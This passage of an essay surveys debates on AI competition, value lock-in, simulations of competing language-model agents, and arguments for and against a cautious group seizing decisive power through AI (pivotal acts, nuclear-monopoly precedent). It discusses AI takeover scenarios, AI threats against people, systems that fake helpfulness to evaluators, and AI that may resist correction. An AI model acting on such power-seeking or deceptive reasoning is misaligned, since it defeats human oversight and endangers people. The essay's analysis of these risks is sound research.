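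Dai objects that even a one-time loss could be very large, because people might conclude after reflection that they should have cared much more about the distant future. Christiano shares this worry and adds that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Deferring a choice also means protecting whoever will make it. An AI that wants only paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people have no equivalent threat. Christiano notes that machines have weaknesses too, since they depend on complex infrastructure. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed, though he thinks this will almost certainly be unnecessary.

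Cautious actors who plan to decide later need to protect people from manipulation as well as keep them alive. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, a rival can leave the AI alone and manipulate Paul. He could talk to people only under strict controls, but then he would lose much of what makes reflection useful. An actor that is sure of its values and has already written its goals into its machines doesn't have this weakness.

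Some ideas are also easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines a world where a slogan like "maximize the complexity of the universe" wins people over more easily than anything subtle. People with the simple ideology could then increase their numbers by persuasion in a way that people with subtler values couldn't copy. He credits Dai with this point and considers it more important than the vulnerability of particular people, partly because it matters before powerful AI exists.

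Simple values may also make alliances easier. Two AIs with explicit goals could write down a compromise and pursue it as a single agent. People who want to keep their options open have no final goals to write down, so they need rules for sharing control of whatever they gain together. If their coalitions are less efficient than the AIs', Taylor's symmetry no longer holds.

Christiano thinks cautious actors have reasonable ways to cooperate. They could split the gains fairly and negotiate later over how to use them. They could also agree to hold a lottery that gives one winner concentrated influence, but delay it until they have grown wiser and struck bargains about what the winner may do. These methods work best among people who trust each other not to do something terrible with their share. He doubts that a human group with shared explicit values would become a major force because it can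 coordinate more easily.

Threats could give a small minority disproportionate influence. If 1 percent of agents credibly threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 percent have no equivalent strategy. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, but can imagine it being a big deal.

He is less concerned about recklessness, where an actor that doesn't care whether the world survives uses productive but dangerous methods, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. His answer covers how likely extinction is but leaves out who gains if the world survives. A developer that skips safety tests and gets lucky will be ahead of one that ran them. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, adds that small groups have less reason to help prevent extinction but benefit just as much when larger groups do.

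Scruples about means are harder to dismiss. Christiano thinks strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to suppress anyone who lacks them. He expects most people's scruples to let them defend themselves and gather resources, but he isn't confident. Dai suggests that a rival might choose methods that create suffering minds, because decent competitors would refuse to copy those methods. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

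He concludes that the assumption is false but close enough to the truth to use as a starting point, partly because a majority can often stop a minority. Many of his readers were more doubtful. In a poll on the forum where the essay appeared, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is good enough to act on. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 28.

### Whether an AI that defers to its user can keep up

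Christiano's plan needs AI that competes as well as any rival but leaves the important decisions to its user. Dai doubts that one system can do both. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Dai argues that people make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. An AI that respects its user's immediate wishes will respect the mistaken ones too, and a rival AI that plans directly for a distant goal can exploit those mistakes.

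He compares it to playing chess against a superhuman machine. A player may know that the machine is gaining better positions but not know what to do about it. The only remedy is to let another machine choose every move with the sole aim of winning, and then the player no longer decides anything.

Christiano replies that Dai has the wrong kind of wish in mind. He expects users to ask for something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company", and to want to stay in control of that influence. Their AI could search for good strategies the same way a rival does, without having to watch the rival and imitate its moves. If a user expects other people's resources to turn out more useful, an AI that serves the user well will go after those resources instead.

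Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two ways. The preferences sounded narrow, like wanting an appointment booked for Tuesday, when Christiano argued that such an AI would be safe, but they seemed to cover almost anything when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions belonged to one stage of training, and that the finished AI would be much more capable than its user. It would act on what the user would, after reflection, want in the near term, such as staying informed and in control.

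This makes the AI more competitive, but it also means the AI has to judge what its user would think after reflecting. Dai points out that it could correctly learn that the user wants to be able to switch it off, but wrongly conclude that the user would change their mind on reflection. Christiano accepts that such a system might not always let people correct it, and says it may be wise to insist that it always does, even when reflection seems to favour something else. That safeguard could make the AI less competitive, which is the trade-off Dai started with.

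Dai and Christiano didn't settle the matter. Dai asked what happens if the user doesn't recognize the value of something, such as a reputation, a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano answered that a user who understood the general argument should do no worse than rivals, but said his own reasoning might be skipping steps or missing something.

How much Dai's objection matters probably depends on what the competition is about. If it is mostly about money, energy and computing power, users only need to know that more is better, and their AI can work out the rest. If success depends on long sequences of moves that look pointless or alarming to a human, users who insist on approving each move will lose to rivals who don't.

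### What competing now uses up

Some ways of competing are irreversible. Shulman's peaceful civilization would burn resources for speed early in the race, as its rivals do, whenever this would eventually leave it with more resources to turn into good lives. If its members later decided that some of the star systems they had burned were worth keeping as they were, they could not restore them.

Dai raised a similar problem. An unaligned AI might use up things that matter for human goals to get things that matter for its own, and people who copied it would discover their mistake too late. He then withdrew the objection because Christiano intends the approach as a stopgap that would end before people reach most of the universe's resources, perhaps within 1,000 years. This answers the objection well for distant galaxies but less well for Earth, where an arms race or a ruined ecosystem could destroy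 things that later wealth could not replace.

Some choices can't wait for the competition to end. One commenter on Christiano's proposal observes that in a race into space, ships would reach places from which they could never communicate with each other again, so people would have to settle some questions before launch. Christiano thinks there will be plenty of time for this, because AI systems can think and bargain in far less time than space travel takes.

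Christiano is less sure about bargains between Alice and Bob. Before either knows who will be more powerful, both have reason to promise each other decent treatment. If they talk slowly while their machines compete at full speed, one of them may be far ahead before they agree, and will then have less reason to make the promise. They could make a quick, minimal agreement at the start, such as not to look at the results until they have negotiated a better agreement. Christiano himself calls such ideas weird.

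In the example from the start of the discussion, one plan was worth 1, the other was worth 0, and acting at once was worth 0.6. Suppose a society that stands aside has a 50 percent chance of still controlling the decision a century later, while one that competes has a 90 percent chance. Suppose also that both would then choose correctly 90 percent of the time, and that the century's delay again takes 1 percent off the better plan's value. Standing aside is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.45, and competing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.80. But if a century of rivalry damages the competing society's judgment so much that its chance of choosing correctly falls below about 67 percent, it would have done better to act at once.

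Machines could limit that damage by doing the competing, but they would also make everything happen faster. Christiano imagined people having ten years or more to reflect, perhaps a generation, but conceded when questioned that this might not be realistic. His best guess, which he doesn't think is very likely to be right, is that some people would deliberate for years or decades after others had quickly agreed not to let them fall far behind for being slow. If he is right, slow thinkers would keep their share because faster actors had agreed to protect it, not through good strategy alone.

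## The view that competition can produce good values

Some writers think cautious actors, including those who compete now and decide later, are wrong to see competition as a threat to their values. They argue that competition produced the values people have today, so it might go on producing values worth having. If so, the conclusion of the selection argument would not be very alarming, even if all four of its premises were true.

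Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this case in a December 2025 keynote at a San Diego workshop on the world after AGI. He contrasts "AI monotheism", where one system gains all the power, with "AI polytheism", where perhaps trillions of systems compete and none dominates. Many people fear the second because of "Meditations on Moloch", an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander worries that extreme competition forces everyone to give up whatever does not help them win. AI systems that copy themselves very quickly might end up caring only about resources and reproduction, though Millidge thinks nature gives reason to doubt this.

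### Why one winner need not take everything

Many kinds of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, so competition does not always leave a single best type. Millidge gives three reasons for this diversity. Most advantages bring diminishing returns. An organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing makes it worse at another. And each new species creates openings for others.

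Competition can lead to what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. As a type spreads, other species evolve ways to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against whoever is winning.

This could greatly change the earlier growth calculation, in which a five-point lead in growth took a group from 1 percent of the world's resources to 98 percent in 200 years. If the lead instead shrinks as the group's share rises and disappears at 30 percent, the share levels off there, however long the competition lasts.

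Frequency-dependent selection protects variety but not any particular type. A cautious group that does worse than its rivals even when it is rare will die out, and the survivors could be varied but all ruthless. Rivals also need time to counter a leader, and they may not have it if the leader doubles its resources every year.

### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge argues that competition also produced much of what people call good. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight each other, so selection favoured drives that hold groups together. Friendship leads people to help each other in trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes far more powerful than the rest. Societies turned these drives into ideals they could teach, such as justice and charity. Many other mammals have similar drives, so Millidge thinks competing AI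 systems might develop something like them.

Millidge is less hopeful about slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure. Alexander's essay treats slack as room for people to pursue what they value, but Millidge thinks behaviour without pressure mostly drifts at random, often into things nobody wants.

Cooperative values do not evolve everywhere, and Millidge lists six conditions that helped produce them in people:

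| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | Gaps in ability could become very large |
| Positive-sum dealings | Both sides gain from trade | Systems that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist for this purpose | Systems that read each other's internal states might make cheating impossible |
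| Memory and reputation | People who will meet again have reason to behave well | Longer lives and better memories could strengthen this |
| Communication | Large groups need it to cooperate | Systems could exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | People follow rules such as "do not steal" because they can't calculate every case | Systems might calculate exactly when cheating pays |

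AI systems would probably do better than people on memory and communication. Equal power is the most doubtful condition. Millidge points out that coalitions can still restrain a system that is stronger than any other, as long as it isn't stronger than all the others together.

But the features that help AI systems cooperate could also end the competition. Millidge thinks ancient empires stopped growing largely because rulers had to rely on generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself instead. Systems might also merge, and Millidge accepts that everything could end up in one "super-mind". He hopes it would need broadly appealing values to attract members. A commenter on the talk replies that a mind devoted to paperclips could absorb one devoted to staples by caring 99 percent about paperclips and 1 percent about staples, and both might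 gain. In a merger like that, a weak party keeps only as much influence as it can bargain for.

### What happened when language models competed

Simulations and mathematical models can test some of these claims by showing that a mechanism works under stated conditions and identifying which changes would reverse it. They cannot show how often those conditions will hold in the real world.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people copy the AI assistants that earn the most. They asked three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded. The models then turned their strategies into code.

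In the public goods game, players keep a unit of money or contribute it to a pot, which is doubled and split equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the shared resource game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that can collapse. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players could see only how many people had cooperated in the previous round.

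The simulated population had 512 users, who played in groups of either 4 or 64. After each set of games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had earned more. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best.

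| Game | Collective-minded users, groups of 4 | Collective-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups, and everyone ended up worse off. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some happened to contain only cooperators and outperformed the rest. In the public goods game, contributors also lose more in a large group. They get back half of each unit they contribute in a group of 4, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64.

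The players had roughly equal power, could gain by cooperating and met repeatedly within each game, but they had no individual reputations and could not talk to each other. The result therefore fits Millidge's claim that cooperation depends on conditions such as reputation and communication, and it is a warning about deploying many anonymous agents without them. It is weaker evidence about whether AI systems would develop values, because only the users' choice of model and instruction evolved.

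### When visible goodness attracts exploitation

Reputation may not be enough if it shows cheats whom to exploit. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet at random and let AI agents act for them. In their example, two cooperators who meet earn 3 each, and two cheats earn 1 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

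Selfish people in the model care only about earnings. "Conditional cooperators" also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, so they cooperate if they think the other side probably will. People can't see each other's type, but they can see whether the other person uses a "moral AI", which always cooperates, or an unconstrained one.

Without moral AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators, but with it, some people cooperate whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth. If they make up a third, the model implies that 60 percent of them choose moral AI and the other 40 percent cooperate when they meet it. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.16 on average and selfish people earn 1.80, whereas everyone would earn 1 without moral AI.

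In this model, moral AI makes cooperation possible and everyone gains, but selfish people gain more. If the types that earn more become more common, conditional cooperators gradually decline towards a sixth of the population and people stop using moral AI.

Ao and Wu also consider letting people refuse to deal with anyone whose AI they distrust. Both types might then adopt moral AI and shun everyone else, in which case each earns 3 and selection against cooperators stops. Other outcomes still favour the selfish. A cautious actor that visibly commits itself to restraint would therefore want a way to avoid partners who have not done the same. How well this carries over to people is uncertain, because the model assumes that earnings determine which preferences spread, while people also acquire preferences through upbringing and persuasion.

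### Whether cooperation would include the weak

Even a very cooperative society can treat outsiders badly. One commenter on Millidge's talk says that competition produced kindness mainly among humans of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Another gives the example of corporations, which have reputations and make agreements. This commenter does not care about corporations for their own sake and says a world containing only them would be dead.

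AI systems' dependence on people might protect people even if the two have unequal power. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao model families of AI systems that share software and equipment, so that a single shock can disable them all. In normal times, each system either helps people, which slows its own growth, or uses all its resources to copy itself. After a shock, people repair the systems that helped them.

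Let *p* be the chance of a shock in each period, *c* the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and *f* the share of a family's systems that help. In the simplest case, people always identify the helpers correctly, give no other rewards, and are the only source of repairs. The family's long-run growth then depends on

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*),

which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or when every system helps if *p*/*c* is above 1. With a 5 percent chance of a shock and a 10 percent cost, selection favours families in which half the systems help.

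Lo and Zhao simulated six families with different shares of helpers. The family with no helpers disappeared at the first shock. Runs of shocks favoured families with many helpers, while calm periods favoured those with fewer. Over time, the family in which half the systems helped became the most common.

That protection could disappear as AI becomes more independent. If shocks have a 2 percent chance and helping costs 10 percent, selection favours AI systems that don't help at all once they can provide about a fifth as much repair as people can. A growing AI population could also spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly, and people might leave it to someone else to check which systems are helpful.

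Punishing unhelpful systems works only up to a point, because evaluators make mistakes. In one example, a cut of 12 to 56 percent in the growth of systems judged unhelpful favours real help. A larger cut favours systems that spend resources to look helpful.

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the numbers involved. They also assume that copies of a system choose independently, although real copies might all behave the same way. Their results support the limited hope that selection can favour AI that helps weaker people, as long as the AI needs those people and they reward the systems that help them.

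### What competition might strip away

In Lo and Zhao's model, "aligned" describes what a system does, not why. One commenter on Millidge's talk thinks the reason matters a great deal. People quickly drop habits that are merely useful, as the commenter did with asking parents for lifts once it stopped making sense. Cooperation that rests on usefulness would end as soon as betrayal became more useful, and the commenter does not count it as friendship. A capable AI could work out when to cooperate, explore or show anger without any of the feelings that lead humans to do so.

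Carlsmith lists other goods that competition might erode, including pleasure, beauty and concern for the weak. Like Bostrom, he worries about losing leisure and consciousness. He compares consciousness to holidays in a very demanding job, where an employer may allow only as much time off as workers need to keep going.

A world with locust-like values could still contain a lot of cooperation, since its inhabitants would need to divide work and build ships. They might also invent remarkable things, but they would put everything they produced into further growth or into weapons, which Carlsmith imagines them building gladly. Music, rest and care for those who could not contribute would survive only if they helped the inhabitants expand.

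Human values could survive the end of human labour, as in Christiano's plan to let machines do the competing. Carlsmith compares this to parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but it happens because the parents love their children. Carlsmith assumes that a good future needs agents who care about making it good, though he admits this isn't obvious. Millidge is more open to the idea that competition could produce good things as by-products. That seems more plausible for trust, which helps groups win, than for leisure among machines that never tire.

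One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks unrestrained locusts pose a modest danger. The commenter sees about an 80 percent chance that space is easier to defend than to attack, and concludes that letting locusts compete freely would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value. The estimate depends almost entirely on how strong defenders turn out to be.

Human values are also weak evidence that competition produces good ones. A commenter on Millidge's talk suggests that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Those omnivores would probably approve of their own values too. People's approval of the values they inherited therefore gives little reason to expect that they would approve of the values competition produces next.

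A reply in that discussion, apparently from Millidge, accepts much of this. It says competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not always. Cooperation might be common in the future without including humans or resembling what they value.

### Hanson's case against suspending competition

Showing that competition has serious faults does not show that people could safely suspend it. Robin Hanson, whose colonization model gives one of the bleakest pictures of competition, is also a leading critic of the proposed cure. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacks the long reflection. A forum discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, reproduces his main argument:

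1. Many small local choices are correlated. Within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost.
2. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. It would amount to a world government.
3. People would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal.
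4. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the arrangement might last forever.

One participant in the discussion replies that a long reflection need only rule out changes that are impossible to reverse, even in principle, and could allow many that are very hard to undo. Another answers that, if difficulty doesn't count, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. Advocates of the long reflection therefore need to say how difficult a reversal has to be before they would forbid a change. A strict limit would require the controls Hanson fears, and a loose one might let values become fixed anyway.

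Other participants would accept the risk of stagnation because they think a static world would be better than human extinction, or than an economy of software minds edited to suit their employers. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes such an economy, in which "ems" are software copies of human brains. He says this economy contains much that he values, perhaps more than today's world does. He would prefer an unrestrained age of ems to an eternal long reflection, and he doubts that the rules people chose after reflecting would improve it. The participants therefore disagree about what makes a future good as well as about what competition will do.

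Hanson's later work on "cultural drift" gives another reason to distrust deliberation without competition. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines his reasoning. Cultures' habits stay adaptive more because cultures compete with each other than because of changes within each culture. Over the past few centuries, many cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war have become less common, so bad cultural changes now face much less selection. Hanson treats falling birth rates as a sign that the dominant world culture is becoming less adaptive. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that cultures need enough variety and selection pressure to keep up with a changing environment and their own drift.

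If he is right, a long reflection could make the problem worse, because it would keep the whole world safe under shared rules while people argued. People could come to accept ideas without anyone finding out what it was like to live by them. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a related worry, that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

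But "adaptive" here means good at surviving and spreading, which is different from being good. Many people have small families because they want them. A shrinking culture may lose influence to faster-growing ones, but that repeats the selection argument and doesn't show that the faster-growing cultures have better values.

In his post "Directed Culture Trials", Hanson warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. He usually advises testing new ideas in small trials and letting the successful ones spread. Cautious actors could accept much of this. For example, the expiring laws that MacAskill recommends would let a society try something and then drop it. But trials are much less useful for irreversible choices, because a single failure may leave no chance to try again.

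Hanson's objection is also strongest against stopping nearly all irreversible change for centuries. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think longer about especially important decisions. One participant in the forum discussion suggests a decades-long moratorium on the most transformative AI, while other progress continues more slowly. That would need far less control than a full long reflection, though the governments involved would still have to keep each other from breaking the moratorium.

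## The view that cautious actors should take power first

A moratorium on dangerous AI works only if someone can stop those who break it. If governments can't enforce it on each other, cautious actors could take the more drastic step of gaining enough power to enforce it themselves, and hold that power in trust while humanity works out what it values.

The case for doing so has five premises:

1. If nobody intervenes, the least scrupulous actors will end up in control.
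2. Their control would be permanent and would go badly.
3. A cautious group could get enough power to stop them.
4. It would use that power only to prevent irreversible harm, and would later hand it to a fairer process.
5. Nothing less drastic would work in time.

If all five are true, a cautious group should seize power before its rivals can. The first two come from the selection argument, but someone who accepts them can still doubt that the group could win, that it would give power back, or that it has no better option.

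Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes close to defending the whole argument in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI but doesn't expect one, so he thinks a small group will probably have to end the period in which anyone could destroy the world with AI. He wants that group to then pass the larger choices to a process that leaves room for moral growth. Like MacAskill, he doesn't want any present-day society to lock in its values. He refers to Ord's long reflection, though he thinks a short one might be enough.

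Soares is mainly worried that uncontrolled AI will kill everyone. Seizing power to prevent that is easier to justify than seizing it to stop rivals with worse values, because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad. A group that wants to stop its ideological rivals has to trust its judgment of their values while doubting its own values. A person can be sure that Stalin's values should not rule the universe without knowing whose should, but such a judgment is much harder to make when the rivals are merely overconfident.

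### How much power would be enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could then create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he explains that a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. It need not use this control much. A singleton run by a superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. A trustee would presumably want a singleton that intervened about this little.

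Wealth alone may not give anyone this kind of lead. Assadi points out that North Korea has far more influence than its small economy would suggest, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. A state that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries but leave nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove deterrence as well. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

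Some people want democracies to use AI to gain a large military lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing for such a lead, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

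*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical, because a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals. A system that could easily defeat today's AI might have no such advantage over one slightly behind it. Followers can also learn from the leader's models, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead. The paper accepts that rapid self-improvement could still open a large gap, unless the returns soon diminish.

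A private group would be even further from taking power. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano notes that even if a billion-dollar project became 10,000 times as productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. He thinks a firm that did come to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to steal everyone else's.

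### Pivotal acts and Critch's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that the few people who first develop AGI must prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. They would do this through a "pivotal act", a single large action that falls short of taking over the world. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so if the leader builds only a weak, safe system, one of the others will soon build a dangerous one. He thinks an agreement among the most powerful developers would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

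His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also thinks no weak system could do it. A cautious group would therefore have to operate the kind of machine it fears, and get it right on the first attempt.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, replied in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that another project will probably build an unsafe system if the world lets other projects continue. But he denies that the first developer should therefore attack the others. A developer will probably have other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

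Critch thinks that even planning a pivotal act does harm. Other companies would fear an attack and take more risks to get ahead. The planners would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and as the team grew, its members might start to distrust each other too. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch wants humanity to have some way of disabling dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning it.

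One commenter answers that people who favor pivotal acts disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions to act, not because they have made a logical mistake. In the commenter's view, leaving a job to the United Nations is no use if nobody can get the UN to care.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that many states and companies could each build part of a network that detects rogue AI and disables it with electromagnetic pulses. Yudkowsky asks in the comments who would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thinks the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He is right that sharing the work would not remove the need for coercion. But it could greatly affect who holds power afterwards, because a network that needs several governments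 to operate it is harder for any one of them to abuse.

### Why rivals would not trust a promise of restraint

Even if a cautious group sincerely intended to give power back, its rivals might attack to stop it from getting that power. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon explained such attacks as the result of a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side can't bind its future self to keep it. Sovereign states face this problem because they have no equivalent of the courts that enforce contracts between companies.

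Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger state has an 80 percent chance of winning everything if it fights now, so it expects 70 from war and its rival expects 10. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 75 to 25. But suppose the rival is growing, and in a few years will have a 70 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 60 from a war and would accept no less in a peaceful split, leaving the other state with 40 at most. The state that is stronger today therefore does better to attack now, unless it can gain a great deal in the meantime.

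If the rival's chance of winning were going to rise only from 20 to 30 percent, it would later expect 20 from war, so it would still keep to a split that gave it 25. Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. Anyone who plans to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI is aiming for about the largest and fastest shift imaginable.

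*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the United States using a lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. Foreign governments might fear this enough to risk nuclear war to prevent it. A group that promised to hold power in trust would also struggle to reassure them, unless it found a way to make its promise credible.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that rivals might not attack, because their leaders have no experience of such AI and may dismiss it as science fiction. But if they saw a rival's systems improving explosively, they might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts strong incentives for sabotage or missile strikes once a decisive advantage looks imminent. A plan to take power first is therefore safest while nobody else takes it seriously, which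 gives the planners a reason to keep it secret.

### Preemption and prevention

Writers on the ethics of war distinguish preemption, striking an enemy that is about to attack, from prevention, striking a rival that may become a threat later. Taking power to stop others from dominating the distant future is nearly always prevention.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thinks Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met this standard. But he rejects wars fought only to stop a neighbor from growing stronger. The neighbor has done nothing wrong by growing, and a rule that allowed such wars would permit one whenever the balance of power shifted.

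David Luban (2004) makes a similar argument in "Preventive War". If every state were allowed to attack a rival because it feared the rival's future strength, the rival could cite the danger of such an attack as a reason to attack first, and wars would become far too common. Luban makes an exception for a state that faces a "rogue" neighbor with a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to act on it. An attack by such a neighbor may be so likely that the threatened state can treat it as if it were imminent.

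These standards would probably allow someone to disable an AI that was about to kill people. They give much less support to attacking a competitor's laboratory because it might build such an AI in two years, and almost none to attacking people merely because they are sure of their values and compete well. A peaceful religious community that settled planets faster than everyone else would meet none of Luban's conditions.

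A defender of early action can reply that waiting for an attack to become imminent makes sense only if it can still be stopped then. If a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead, the last chance to resist may come long before the rival does anything aggressive. This is a serious objection to requiring imminence, but the rival can make the same argument, because it can see that the cautious group is also seeking an unbeatable lead.

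### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarizes a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes two ways the United States might have used this lead to create a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened the Soviet Union, attacking if the threat failed. Or it could have tried to use its monopoly to establish a world government.

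Some very capable people favored war or the threat of it. The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory, advocated a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. His best-known remark, that anyone who proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow should ask why not today, comes from his obituary in *Life* magazine. The obituary dated the remark to 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic weapons. He hoped the threat would be enough. Russell later campaigned against nuclear weapons. For years he denied that he had supported preventive war, but he admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

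The American government tried a gentler approach in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have taken control of atomic weapons, and no country could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. Soviet leaders saw that the United States and its allies could outvote them, and the plan failed.

The United States had several reasons not to strike. Declassified figures show that it had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers led by Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect such an attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb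 in 1953, so leaders did not know how little time they had.

Many Americans would also have found such an attack abhorrent. In September 1950 President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and the Air Force suspended a general who had publicly advocated it. Dialogue Review adds that states rarely risk everything for a chance of more, and that any group trying to take over the world has to worry about splits in its own ranks.

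The United States therefore probably never had a decisive strategic advantage. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed about this. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's estimate supports the second reader.

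The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but how strongly this supports American restraint depends on how likely someone thought war was beforehand. Suppose that in 1948 one person thought there was a 95 percent chance of nuclear war unless the United States struck first, while another put the chance at 20 percent. Peace was 16 times as likely on the second view (80 percent against 5), so it is strong evidence against people who were nearly certain of war. If the pessimist had instead said 40 percent, peace would have been only a third more likely on the optimist's view, and so only weak evidence about who was right. The outcome also can't show what a first strike would have led to, and if there had been a nuclear war, fewer people would be alive to conclude that restraint was a mistake.

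The case does show that an actor can decline to seize power and still keep its influence. The United States remained a leading power, and its main rival collapsed in 1991. But the United States kept building nuclear weapons throughout, so it showed restraint in using force but hardly any in competing.

Bostrom thinks AI could remove many of the obstacles of the 1940s. An AI system seeking power might be much more willing to gamble than a government, and would not have internal factions to manage. A country might also be able to disarm all the others without killing anyone. That possibility is probably the best answer to people who treat the nuclear case as a precedent, because a bloodless seizure would avoid much of the harm that would have made an attack on the Soviet Union so terrible. But an unscrupulous actor could use the same method just as easily.

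### What happens when several groups reason this way

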